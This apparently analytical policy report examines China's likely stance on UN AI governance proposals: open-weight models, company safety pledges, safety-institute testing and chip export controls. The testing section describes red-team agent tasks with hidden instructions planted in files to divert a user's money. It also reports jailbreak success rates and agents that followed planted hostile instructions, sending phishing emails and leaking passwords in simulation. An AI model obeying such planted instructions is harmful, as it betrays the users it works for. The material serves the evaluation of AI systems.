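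This affects Chinese companies more than American ones, since the leading American developers keep their best models closed. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that cheap, powerful open models underpin China's AI diplomacy and its bid to make rules. Developing countries also benefit more tangibly from a model they can download, adapt and run than from a seat at a meeting.

Companies have their own reasons to release models openly. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that open releases attract investors and staff, and that firms short of chips find it hard to serve many users while training their next model. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, also makes a safety argument, that security comes from openness and not from barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). This is plausible for defenders who want to inspect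 their own software, but it does little to address the worry that a model could teach someone to make a pathogen.

Beijing has not settled its own policy on open models. In July 2026 Xi encouraged open source and, in the same speech, called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Days earlier, the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, and the options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. OODA Loop's *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips* adds that foreigners could still have used the models as a service. Yet Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that the heads of Chinese labs said that month that they felt no government pressure to close their models.

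Then in October China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. Analysts disagree about what the controls mean for open-weight models. CNAS saw a possible shift away from them, while Concordia AI's newsletter said the controls would not end open-weight releases. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicts an outcome between these two, with stricter treatment for riskier models.

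Webster's explanation for the delay seems the most convincing. The best open Chinese models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones, so officials can expect a new danger to appear in the United States first and can still stop a Chinese release afterwards. A serious incident could change their minds quickly. The strategy's weakness is that they could not recall models already published.

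Beijing might well limit open weights itself while opposing a UN text that did so, because it would want to choose the timing and the exceptions. Limits would also hurt China diplomatically, because it could hardly keep accusing the United States of blocking developing countries' access to technology while stopping those countries from downloading Chinese models.

### Company promises in an assembly of states

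The Seoul commitments do not fit easily into the UN's work because companies, rather than states, made them, and the General Assembly addresses its recommendations to governments. The UK government announced that it and South Korea had "secured" the commitments, and stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had joined the one on halting development. But the Chinese government itself promised nothing, so if the Chinese company Zhipu broke its commitments, Britain could complain only to Zhipu.

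The UN can deal with companies directly. Under the Global Compact, which it launched in 2000, thousands of firms have promised to respect principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. With a similar register for AI developers, the promises would stay voluntary but two host governments would no longer be in charge of them. The register would not include a procedure for dealing with companies that broke their promises.

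Beijing does not seem to object to companies helping to make rules. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), written to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, lists companies among those who should coordinate on safety. The Initiative also gives companies a role, and companies helped to draft version 3.0 of the framework. Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* reported that sixteen Chinese science and technology organisations issued their own initiative in 2026, which calls for such organisations to support rule-making and standards.

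But in all these cases, the companies work within a process that the state organises or at least oversees. The internet regulator guided the drafting of version 3.0, and the industry ministry's think tank runs the Alliance. The commerce ministry called in developers to discuss foreign access to models. Beijing seems happy for companies to advise, draft and make commitments as long as a government makes the final decision. It would probably resist a UN process that gave OpenAI or Google the same standing as a member state, and many developing countries would have their own reasons to agree.

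No Chinese official appears to have criticised Zhipu for making a safety promise at a foreign summit, under a text signed mostly by American companies, or criticised the two Chinese companies that were able to join later. The British and Korean role might have been expected to bother Beijing more. The likeliest reason for the lack of criticism is that the commitments left each company's thresholds to the company and its home government. Beijing lost no authority over Zhipu, and it benefited from having a Chinese company on a list that the rest of the world was reading.

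### Three possible resolutions

If the sponsors ask the General Assembly only to take note of the companies' pledges, I expect China to join consensus. China signed the Paris summit's statement in 2025, which noted the voluntary commitments made in Seoul, so it would have little reason to object now. It might ask the sponsors to mention the Alliance's commitments too, and they could agree without giving anything up. The resolution would not affect open weights and would have very little effect on anything else, although it might embarrass signatories that have published nothing.

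A more useful resolution would ask every government to obtain similar pledges from its own developers. This would address the structural problem, because companies would answer to their governments, which would answer to the Assembly. It would also suit China, which would decide how to apply the pledges and already has an organisation that could collect them.

The argument would be over the word "similar". If the sponsors left it undefined, China could cite the Alliance's commitments to say it had already complied, and might even co-sponsor the text. If they listed public frameworks, thresholds and a promise to halt, Chinese officials would have to ask companies for more than the Alliance did. China's most likely response to the detailed version is "join after amendment". It would probably seek to add "in accordance with national circumstances" and to soften the duty to publish. The promise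 to halt might survive, because companies that set their own thresholds rarely have to stop.

Most countries have no frontier developer and would gain nothing from a promise to collect pledges. The sponsors could offer these countries a benefit by asking developers to share safety information with regulators wherever people use their models. China would find that hard to oppose in front of the Group of 77, but its companies would then have to give foreign governments information they now give only to their own. The developer of an open model often doesn't know who is using it or where, so it would have to publish the information instead.

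Shared thresholds would be much harder to agree on. The law firm Freshfields noted that China was not among the countries that agreed at Seoul to work on them. The substance should be less of an obstacle now than in 2024, because the Shanghai framework has red lines, the standards committee grades risks, and the Party's theory journal has published a warning that AI could threaten human survival.

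But a common threshold would affect countries unequally. American companies would probably reach it first, and Chinese officials might at first welcome a rule that stopped them. But if the threshold were just above what American models could already do, it would keep China's companies in second place, and Beijing would see it as another attempt to hold back China's development. The rule would also restrict open models more if the drafters set a lower limit for downloadable weights. China would then have to choose between the rule and open models, which are among the most attractive things it offers developing countries.

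Writers in Lawfare who had talked to AI researchers in China were more hopeful. They suspect that neither Washington nor Beijing will want everyone to have a powerful hacking tool, and they see room for the two to cooperate. China's draft export controls partly support this view, because they show that Beijing is willing to set a limit on AI-driven hacking. But China set that limit alone and can change it without consulting anyone, whereas departing from a threshold in a UN resolution would cause it some embarrassment.

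If a resolution fixed numerical thresholds, China would most likely abstain, and it might vote against one that singled out open weights or let foreign inspectors decide when a model had exceeded a threshold. It could accept a resolution asking the UN's Scientific Panel to propose thresholds for each government to apply, if the text were amended to protect open models and national discretion. Biological and chemical weapons would be the best subject to start with, because few governments would defend letting models help make them, and developers can leave the most dangerous knowledge out of the training data with little effect on ordinary users. Hacking is a worse place to start because defenders need many of the same skills, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skills even after Moonshot tried to remove them.

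## Testing methods agreed among national AI safety institutes

A limit on what AI models may do is of little use if testers cannot agree whether a model has reached it. Test results depend on the tasks that testers choose, the settings they use and who marks the answers. Ten public bodies, none of them Chinese, have worked together on these problems since November 2024.

### A network that dropped "safety" from its name

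The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members come from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission. In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), they call themselves technical organisations and trace their cooperation to a statement of intent from the Seoul summit six months earlier. All except Kenya also agreed to the leaders' declaration at Seoul, which China did not sign.

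When the members renamed the network in December 2025, Britain became its coordinator. The UK government said the new focus on measurement reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change probably also made it easier for Washington to stay, since the Trump administration had already renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The network had finished its first guide to good practice by the time it met in Seoul in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The guide tells outside evaluators how to define the purpose of a test, choose suitable tasks, keep settings and scoring comparable, bring out a model's full ability, and keep proper records. It leaves governments to decide how much risk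 they will accept. The guide builds on American guidance, which could matter to Beijing if anyone proposed giving the guide universal status.

### A joint test in nine languages

The members also test models together. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a trial run on one model, led by American, British and Singaporean testers just before the launch. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes a second exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

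The third exercise, in 2025, was about agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

Singapore's team put together 156 tasks in English, mostly from public collections, and Kenya wrote some new ones on fraud. The members then translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent had to refuse them to pass. Others were harmless requests that could lead the agent to cause harm. A file it opened might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, which it had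 to ignore. A list of tweets it was asked to post might include a password, which it had to leave out or ask about.

A large closed model and a smaller open one, both unnamed, attempted the tasks with simulated tools. People who knew each language then marked the full record of each model's actions and stated reasoning, and two other models marked the same records separately.

The larger model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 percent depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23 percent. Overall, pass rates were slightly higher in English, but only because of the larger model. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. In English, the agents made execution errors on around 30 percent of the harmless tasks.

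The marking is more relevant to a universal rule. One judge model's marks differed from the human markers' on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23 to 41 percent. The models were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. In one case a judge model identified that an agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. People also disagreed with each other, and could not always settle whether an agent behaves safely if it sends a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

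For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two sets of security puzzles, changing one setting at a time. The choice of puzzle set affected the results far more than any other change. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one model but not the other. One model ran out of its text allowance in about 81 percent of its failures on the harder set, but doubling the allowance hardly helped.

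The members standardised much of the procedure, including the tasks, the definitions of a pass and a failure, the instructions for markers and the scoring formulas. The hacking testers also started from the same settings, with ten attempts at each puzzle. But the fraud and leakage results come from a single run in each language, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. Seah and colleagues say their main aim was to learn how to test agents, not to produce scores. The exercise produced useful advice on method, but no pass mark that a government could write into a rule.

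### China's counterpart

China presented its own AI safety institute in February 2025, at an official side event of the Paris summit. *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, lists the Tsinghua institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute as the organisers. China's safety institute is usually called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in English, but its Chinese name more accurately describes it as a research network.

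Its members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and CAICT, the industry ministry think tank that runs the domestic safety pledge. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, an older body with a similar purpose, is not a member.

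The most detailed account is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) based on dozens of interviews. They found that the association existed mainly to represent China abroad and advise the government. Its leaders credibly claimed official support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear, and its listed address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Its well-connected leading figures include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

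The association does not appear to have published a testing method or tested a model itself. Its members have done both, and the best example is Shanghai AI Laboratory's testing for severe dangers. Singer and colleagues say the members' evaluations range from checking for output that harms China's image to checking whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. They add that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes hard to judge. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the American think tank IAPS, had already identified most of the members as doing work similar to that of the British and American institutes.

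Its known foreign contacts have mostly been at conferences. After Paris, foreign visitors could meet its members at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, as AI Frontiers reported. No joint test with a foreign institute seems to have followed.

### Has China tried to join?

No public document from China or the network appears to show that Beijing applied to join, was invited or was refused. The network's membership lists omit China without explanation, and in early 2025 DigiChina said only that China's part in the network's meetings and joint tests "remained uncertain".

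China had no AI safety institute in November 2024, which is enough to explain its absence from the network's launch. India has an institute but is not a member either, so non-membership alone does not show that the network is aimed at China.

CnAISDA's launch removed the simplest explanation for China's absence from the network, which was that it had no safety institute. But members who did not want China could question whether CnAISDA qualified, since the network's founders described themselves as safety institutes and "government mandated offices", and CnAISDA is an association with unclear official standing. Beijing could avoid this objection by sending CAICT instead. It may not want to join a group that others designed and Britain coordinates, but membership would give it a say in the network's next guides, which are to deal with agents.

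### What American testers found in Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are separate from the network's joint tests. In the joint tests on fraud and hacking, the members did not name the models or compare countries. CAISI names the developers and compares them with American companies, because its duties under President Trump's AI Action Plan include evaluating advanced Chinese models.

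| Models and date | What the testers did | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) | Behind on almost every benchmark and much easier to misuse |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Tested hacking, software, science and mathematics | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones |
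| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Used nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them not public | About eight months behind, but cheaper than a similar American model on five benchmarks out of seven |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, with UK AISI | Set 41 tasks on exploiting software flaws and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

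The first evaluation contained the most damaging safety results. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow hostile instructions planted in their tasks, and some sent phishing emails or passed on users' passwords in the simulation.

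Alongside its security tests, CAISI ran a political one. It counted how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the report as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A Republican congressman, Darin LaHood, hoped the findings would win support for his bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

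The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was more restrained. CAISI used a method from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and sets the chance of success at σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly twelve times those of DeepSeek's model.

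DeepSeek's model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but about level with one released eight months earlier on CAISI's. CAISI (2026) committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that the model was good value. The measurement looks honest, but the comparison depends on who picks the tasks, and DeepSeek cannot check the results on those that CAISI keeps private.

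Two members of the institutes' network carried out the Kimi K3 test. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target software in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the simulated company.

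Beijing does not appear to have answered any of these evaluations officially, and its closest statements concern other disputes. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused the United States of "politicizing and instrumentalising" technology after American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. In November 2026 the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning rebuked Britain, whose cyber security agency had predicted frequent Chinese hacking with AI. She said such claims would damage Britain's credibility in cooperation on AI safety and that new rules on AI's cyber risks should come from the UN, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). She was not talking about UK AISI, but Beijing may see little difference between two British agencies that both assess Chinese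 AI.

### Weights and secrets

Distrust is probably a bigger obstacle than access to models, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without asking. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips, and UK AISI tested that model and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to see how far open models lagged at hacking.

Chinese testers are in a worse position with American models because the best ones are closed. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the British and American testers used closed American models with some safeguards switched off, to see everything the models could do. That presumably required the developers' help, which no Chinese institute is known to have had. So if a UN text promised all testers equal access, American companies would have to open up more than Chinese ones.

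Secrecy limits what either side could share. China's law on state secrets covers some science and technology, and its draft export controls would restrict AI tools that find software flaws, which might include the tools needed for a good hacking test. Sharing results can also be dangerous, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone else. The network's members share this worry. Canada's institute favours disclosing a test's purpose and method but would withhold sensitive biological, chemical and cyber data, as well as techniques for defeating safeguards. China could probably accept this approach, since it would also protect Chinese secrets.

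### Sharing methods, accepting results and admitting testers

Sponsors could ask the General Assembly to support common testing methods, mutual acceptance of test results, or access for foreign testers. China would probably respond very differently to each request.

Testing methods would be the easiest for China to accept. A resolution could encourage governments to ensure that testers define their purpose, record their settings, repeat their tests and acknowledge the limits of their results. China called for risk-based testing in 2023 and 2025, and such a text would not restrict technology or override national law. China would probably join consensus, and might co-sponsor if the text also offered training and computing power to testers in poorer countries. Kenya is the network's only African member, so the sponsors would have to do more than point to its membership. If they asked the Assembly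 to endorse the network's guide by name, China would more likely push for an amendment to remove the name and abstain if the amendment failed.

The sponsors would have to leave out any standard for which political answers are correct. A chatbot that gives Beijing's account of Taiwan could do well on China's own content tests and badly on CAISI's test for party narratives, and better statistics won't resolve that conflict. The sponsors could limit the text to dangers that the Chinese and US governments both recognise, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

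Getting countries to accept each other's results is harder, although China itself has proposed "mutual recognition platforms". A regulator in Nairobi or Jakarta could rely on a test done in Beijing or London without needing its own laboratory. But the regulator would have to know that laboratories in both cities would reach the same result, and the joint exercise suggests that they might not when testing agents. It would also have to know that the company was selling the same version of the model that the laboratory had tested, with the same safeguards.

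China would probably co-sponsor a paragraph that encouraged governments to work towards recognising each other's test results. It could present the idea as its own, and the paragraph would not oblige any government to accept a particular result. If the text told governments to accept foreign results in place of their own tests, China would ask for an exception for its domestic security assessments. Without one, it would probably abstain.

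Washington might be the less willing of the two. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ from others "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", and compared their spread to that of Huawei's telecoms equipment. A legislator who believes that will not be reassured by a certificate from Shanghai, or even from Singapore. The concern has some basis, because testers can miss a deliberately hidden weakness, but it applies to any model whose developer the tester does not trust.

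Access for foreign testers would meet the most resistance. China would probably vote against a text that required developers to admit foreign inspectors or hand over unreleased models, because this requirement would take decisions about Chinese companies away from the Chinese government. The United States, which objects to international control of AI, would probably also vote against it. A text that only encouraged companies to invite testers they choose would have a better chance of being adopted, and China might join consensus on it.

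Foreign testers can examine open Chinese models after release, but they would need earlier access for their findings to affect the release. The most Beijing would accept may be a pre-release test by a Chinese institute, using a method that foreigners helped write.

### Through the standards bodies

The institutes' methods could reach most of the world through international standards, without a vote in the General Assembly. China takes part in the joint committee on AI run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), although the American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat. In the 2025 Action Plan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wanted industry to help develop security standards faster.

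A member country's experts can propose the network's advice on settings or record-keeping as a draft, which Chinese experts can then help rewrite. An international standard passes only if two thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all the votes are negative, so China could not block one alone. On the scale of responses, China would most likely join after amendment, and it could well offer to lead the drafting of some parts.

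ISO and the IEC also publish a general standard for the competence of testing laboratories, and accreditation bodies in many countries, including China, already accept one another's approvals under it. Governments could extend this mutual recognition to AI tests once the methods are reliable enough, which would be much simpler than negotiating a new system at the UN.

Almost every government belongs to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, which gives it a stronger claim to universal status than ISO or the IEC. Developing countries have their own seats there, while many struggle to send experts to ISO's technical committees. China might prefer the ITU for those reasons. But the ITU specialises in telecommunications, and the institutes' methods are closer to the software testing that the ISO and IEC committee already covers. The sponsors could write the standard at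 ISO and the IEC and ask the ITU to help poorer countries use it.

However, an ISO standard often takes two or three years to develop, and a hard AI test can become easy in a few months. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, four closed models had already completed the simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. A standard should therefore set how testers choose, run and report their tests, and leave the tasks to the laboratories, which can replace them as models improve. Chinese and American laboratories could then follow the same standard and still choose tasks that favoured their own country's models, unless the standard also required them to commit to their tasks in advance, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

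## Coalitions that control the supply of AI chips

American export controls are meant to stop Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, whereas following the G7 code, the Seoul commitments or the institutes' testing guide would not change which chips a company could buy. The controls are also binding law, unlike the other club-made texts, and Washington has spent four years persuading other governments to apply similar ones.

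### How the controls work

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to ship the most advanced AI chips, or the machines for making them, to China. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally presumed it would refuse applications. A year later it widened the controls, extending the licence requirement for chipmaking equipment beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

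The controls depend on who owns the buyer as well as where it is. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The requirement therefore covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example.

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them. The United States regulates these chips through its foreign direct product rule. If a factory abroad uses certain American software, technology or equipment to make a chip above the performance limits, the chip needs an American licence even if it never enters the United States. Almost every advanced factory depends on American equipment, so the rule covers nearly all of the world's best AI chips.

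Chipmaking machines are a harder case, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some that nobody else can. ASML of the Netherlands is the only producer of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits, and the Dutch government has never allowed one to be exported to China. In 2023, after talks with Washington, the Netherlands began requiring export licenses for some of ASML's older machines, and Japan did the same for 23 kinds of equipment. Neither government named China in its rules. The three countries' controls still don't match, and American senators have proposed compelling the Netherlands and Japan to copy US limits on Chinese chipmakers, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026).

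This coalition rests on national laws that partly overlap. It has no founding treaty or common list of rules, so its members would have to write a text before they could ask the UN to endorse one.

The United States has also loosened some of its chip controls. In January 2026, BIS dropped the presumption of denial for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, and began reviewing license applications case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and proof that the sales would not cause shortages for American customers.

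### The rule on rented computing power

A Chinese developer that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them at a data centre in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security moved to stop this in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

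"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Leading developers train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule covers projects far smaller than the training of a frontier model.

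Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how BIS tried to close the obvious loopholes in the limit. An operator that runs several data centres as a single network must count them together. An operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence if it later rents enough of them to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

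BIS also restricted chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt there if they meet reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tougher licensing. The dispute over chip controls now involves these governments as well as Washington and Beijing, which matters in the UN General Assembly, where each of them has a vote.

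### Pax Silica and the draft letter

ITIF describes the Pax Silica declaration as a framework for strengthening supply chains, coordinating on economic security, and increasing trusted production and investment among members. Pax Silica does not itself restrict exports. The seven founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. According to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), nine more parties signed at a summit in Washington in June 2026, and the initiative aims to reduce global dependence on China.

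Observers have disagreed about how exclusive the group is. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2026) on what India could gain from it noted that some people saw a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The State Department, however, had always presented it as mainly about AI. Reuters reported that Washington wants to use the group to push its partners towards export controls as well as joint projects. This is still an ambition, and a government can sign the declaration without restricting anything.

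In August 2026, a Reuters report carried by the South African news site TechCentral described a draft State Department letter that would make membership of Pax Silica more demanding. The letter was for 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement, a looser American document. Some of them had not joined Pax Silica. American officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urged the countries to "choose deliberately". They added that no country could combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters that the point was "you can't have it both ways", but the letter did not name China.

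Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, had prompted the letter by joining both Pax Silica and WAICO. It was the only country then known to have joined both. The draft had no date, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether the wording would change. The draft is therefore evidence only of what some American officials wanted in August.

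Sending the letter might help Beijing. A month earlier, Chinese diplomats had told the UN that countries should be able to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, and in the draft Washington tells them to do so. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* cites the analyst Rui Ma, who similarly warned that the letter could do Washington more harm than good. China's embassy in Washington replied that it opposed politicising trade and technology, and that doing so would hold back AI worldwide and benefit nobody.

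### What Chinese ministries object to

Chinese officials have used much the same terms since at least May 2025, when American officials warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips. *China urges US to stop tech suppression* (Zhao, 2025) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the United States of overstretching national security, abusing export controls and imposing "malicious blockades" on Chinese AI.

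Later that year, China's commerce ministry opened an investigation into American chip measures under the country's foreign trade law. The ministry's *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Initiation of an Anti-Discrimination Investigation* called the measures "containment and suppression" of China's high-tech industries, including AI. In June 2026, ministry spokesperson He Yongqian again objected to the use of export controls "in the name of national security", according to Beijing Review's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

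China's foreign and commerce ministries condemned the data-centre rule the day after BIS issued it. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it typical economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", China's term for one country trying to enforce its laws in others. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but said it hoped to settle the matter through consultation. The ministry also complained that the rule departed from what the Chinese and US presidents had agreed.

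These complaints closely match the Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. At the UN, the phrase usually means sanctions a government imposes without the Security Council's approval. The ministries' charge of long-arm jurisdiction corresponds to "unilateral", their charge of economic coercion corresponds to "coercive", and they complain about disrupted supply chains nearly every time.

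The Initiative's word "unilateral" fits less well as more governments adopt their own controls. The Netherlands licenses exports of ASML's machines under Dutch law, and China would have to argue that the Dutch acted under pressure. But the Initiative also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, so it covers American controls whether Washington acts alone or with partners.

### The American security case and China's reply

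BIS argues that the computing power used to train a commercial model can also train one for an army or a spy agency. Its examples in the November rule include designing weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. In January 2025, the Biden White House also listed mass surveillance in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and claimed that hostile countries were already using American-made AI for such purposes.

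American officials also want to stay ahead in AI. The same White House document set a goal of having the world's AI run "on American rails". When BIS issued the data-centre rule, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

The aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI makes the chip controls very hard to universalise, even among governments that share the security aim. A government can ask every country to help keep weapons away from terrorists, but it can hardly ask them all to help keep the United States in first place. Supporters of the controls may be right that the two aims are the same, because whoever has the best AI will have a military advantage, but the controls would still be hard to universalise.

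China gave its fullest reply before the November rule existed, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2024). The ministry accepted that "necessary" export controls reduce security risks and that every state has a sovereign right to control goods with both civilian and military uses. It objected to "undue" restrictions that keep peaceful technology from countries that need it to develop.

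The ministry also responded to two American statistics. Washington had pointed out that its controls cover less than one percent of world trade, and China answered that this one percent contains the most advanced equipment. Washington had also said that it refuses only a single-digit percentage of licence applications, and China replied that most of the refusals affect developing countries. China gave no figures, and since it counts itself as a developing country, many of those refusals may have been for exports to China.

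Both sides can cite the data-centre rule in their support. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run, which suggests it is trying to separate dangerous uses from harmless ones. Apart from that exemption, though, the rule applies to companies according to where they are headquartered. A Chinese firm training a large model for hospitals needs the same licence as one working for the army, although BIS could treat the two licence applications differently.

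Washington has also treated some controls as negotiable. In September 2025 it extended its blacklists to companies owned by blacklisted firms, then suspended the change that November during a truce with Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. ABC News reported that President Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed other chip restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. These decisions make it easier for Beijing to describe the controls as bargaining tools, though they don't disprove the security case for them.

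### China's resolutions on peaceful uses

China has taken its complaint about export controls to the General Assembly four times since 2021, in resolutions titled "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". These resolutions go through the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and are the best evidence of how the UN's members would divide over a coalition of this kind.

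The first, the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), balances states' duty to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons against their "inalienable right" to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The Assembly noted "with concern" that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries persisted, and it urged states not to keep any restrictions that were incompatible with their obligations. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report back.

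The later texts keep this structure, but China changed several passages that bear directly on chip controls.

| Subject | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complaint | Undue restrictions on developing countries persist | The same | Restrictions are "undue and increasing", and include "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law" |
| Groups that coordinate export controls | Should be open to all states and impose no restrictions on peaceful technology that developing countries need | The same | Should be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", and impose no *undue* restrictions |
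| Next step | The Secretary-General collects views | Governments continue a dialogue | Governments continue the dialogue and might write guiding principles |

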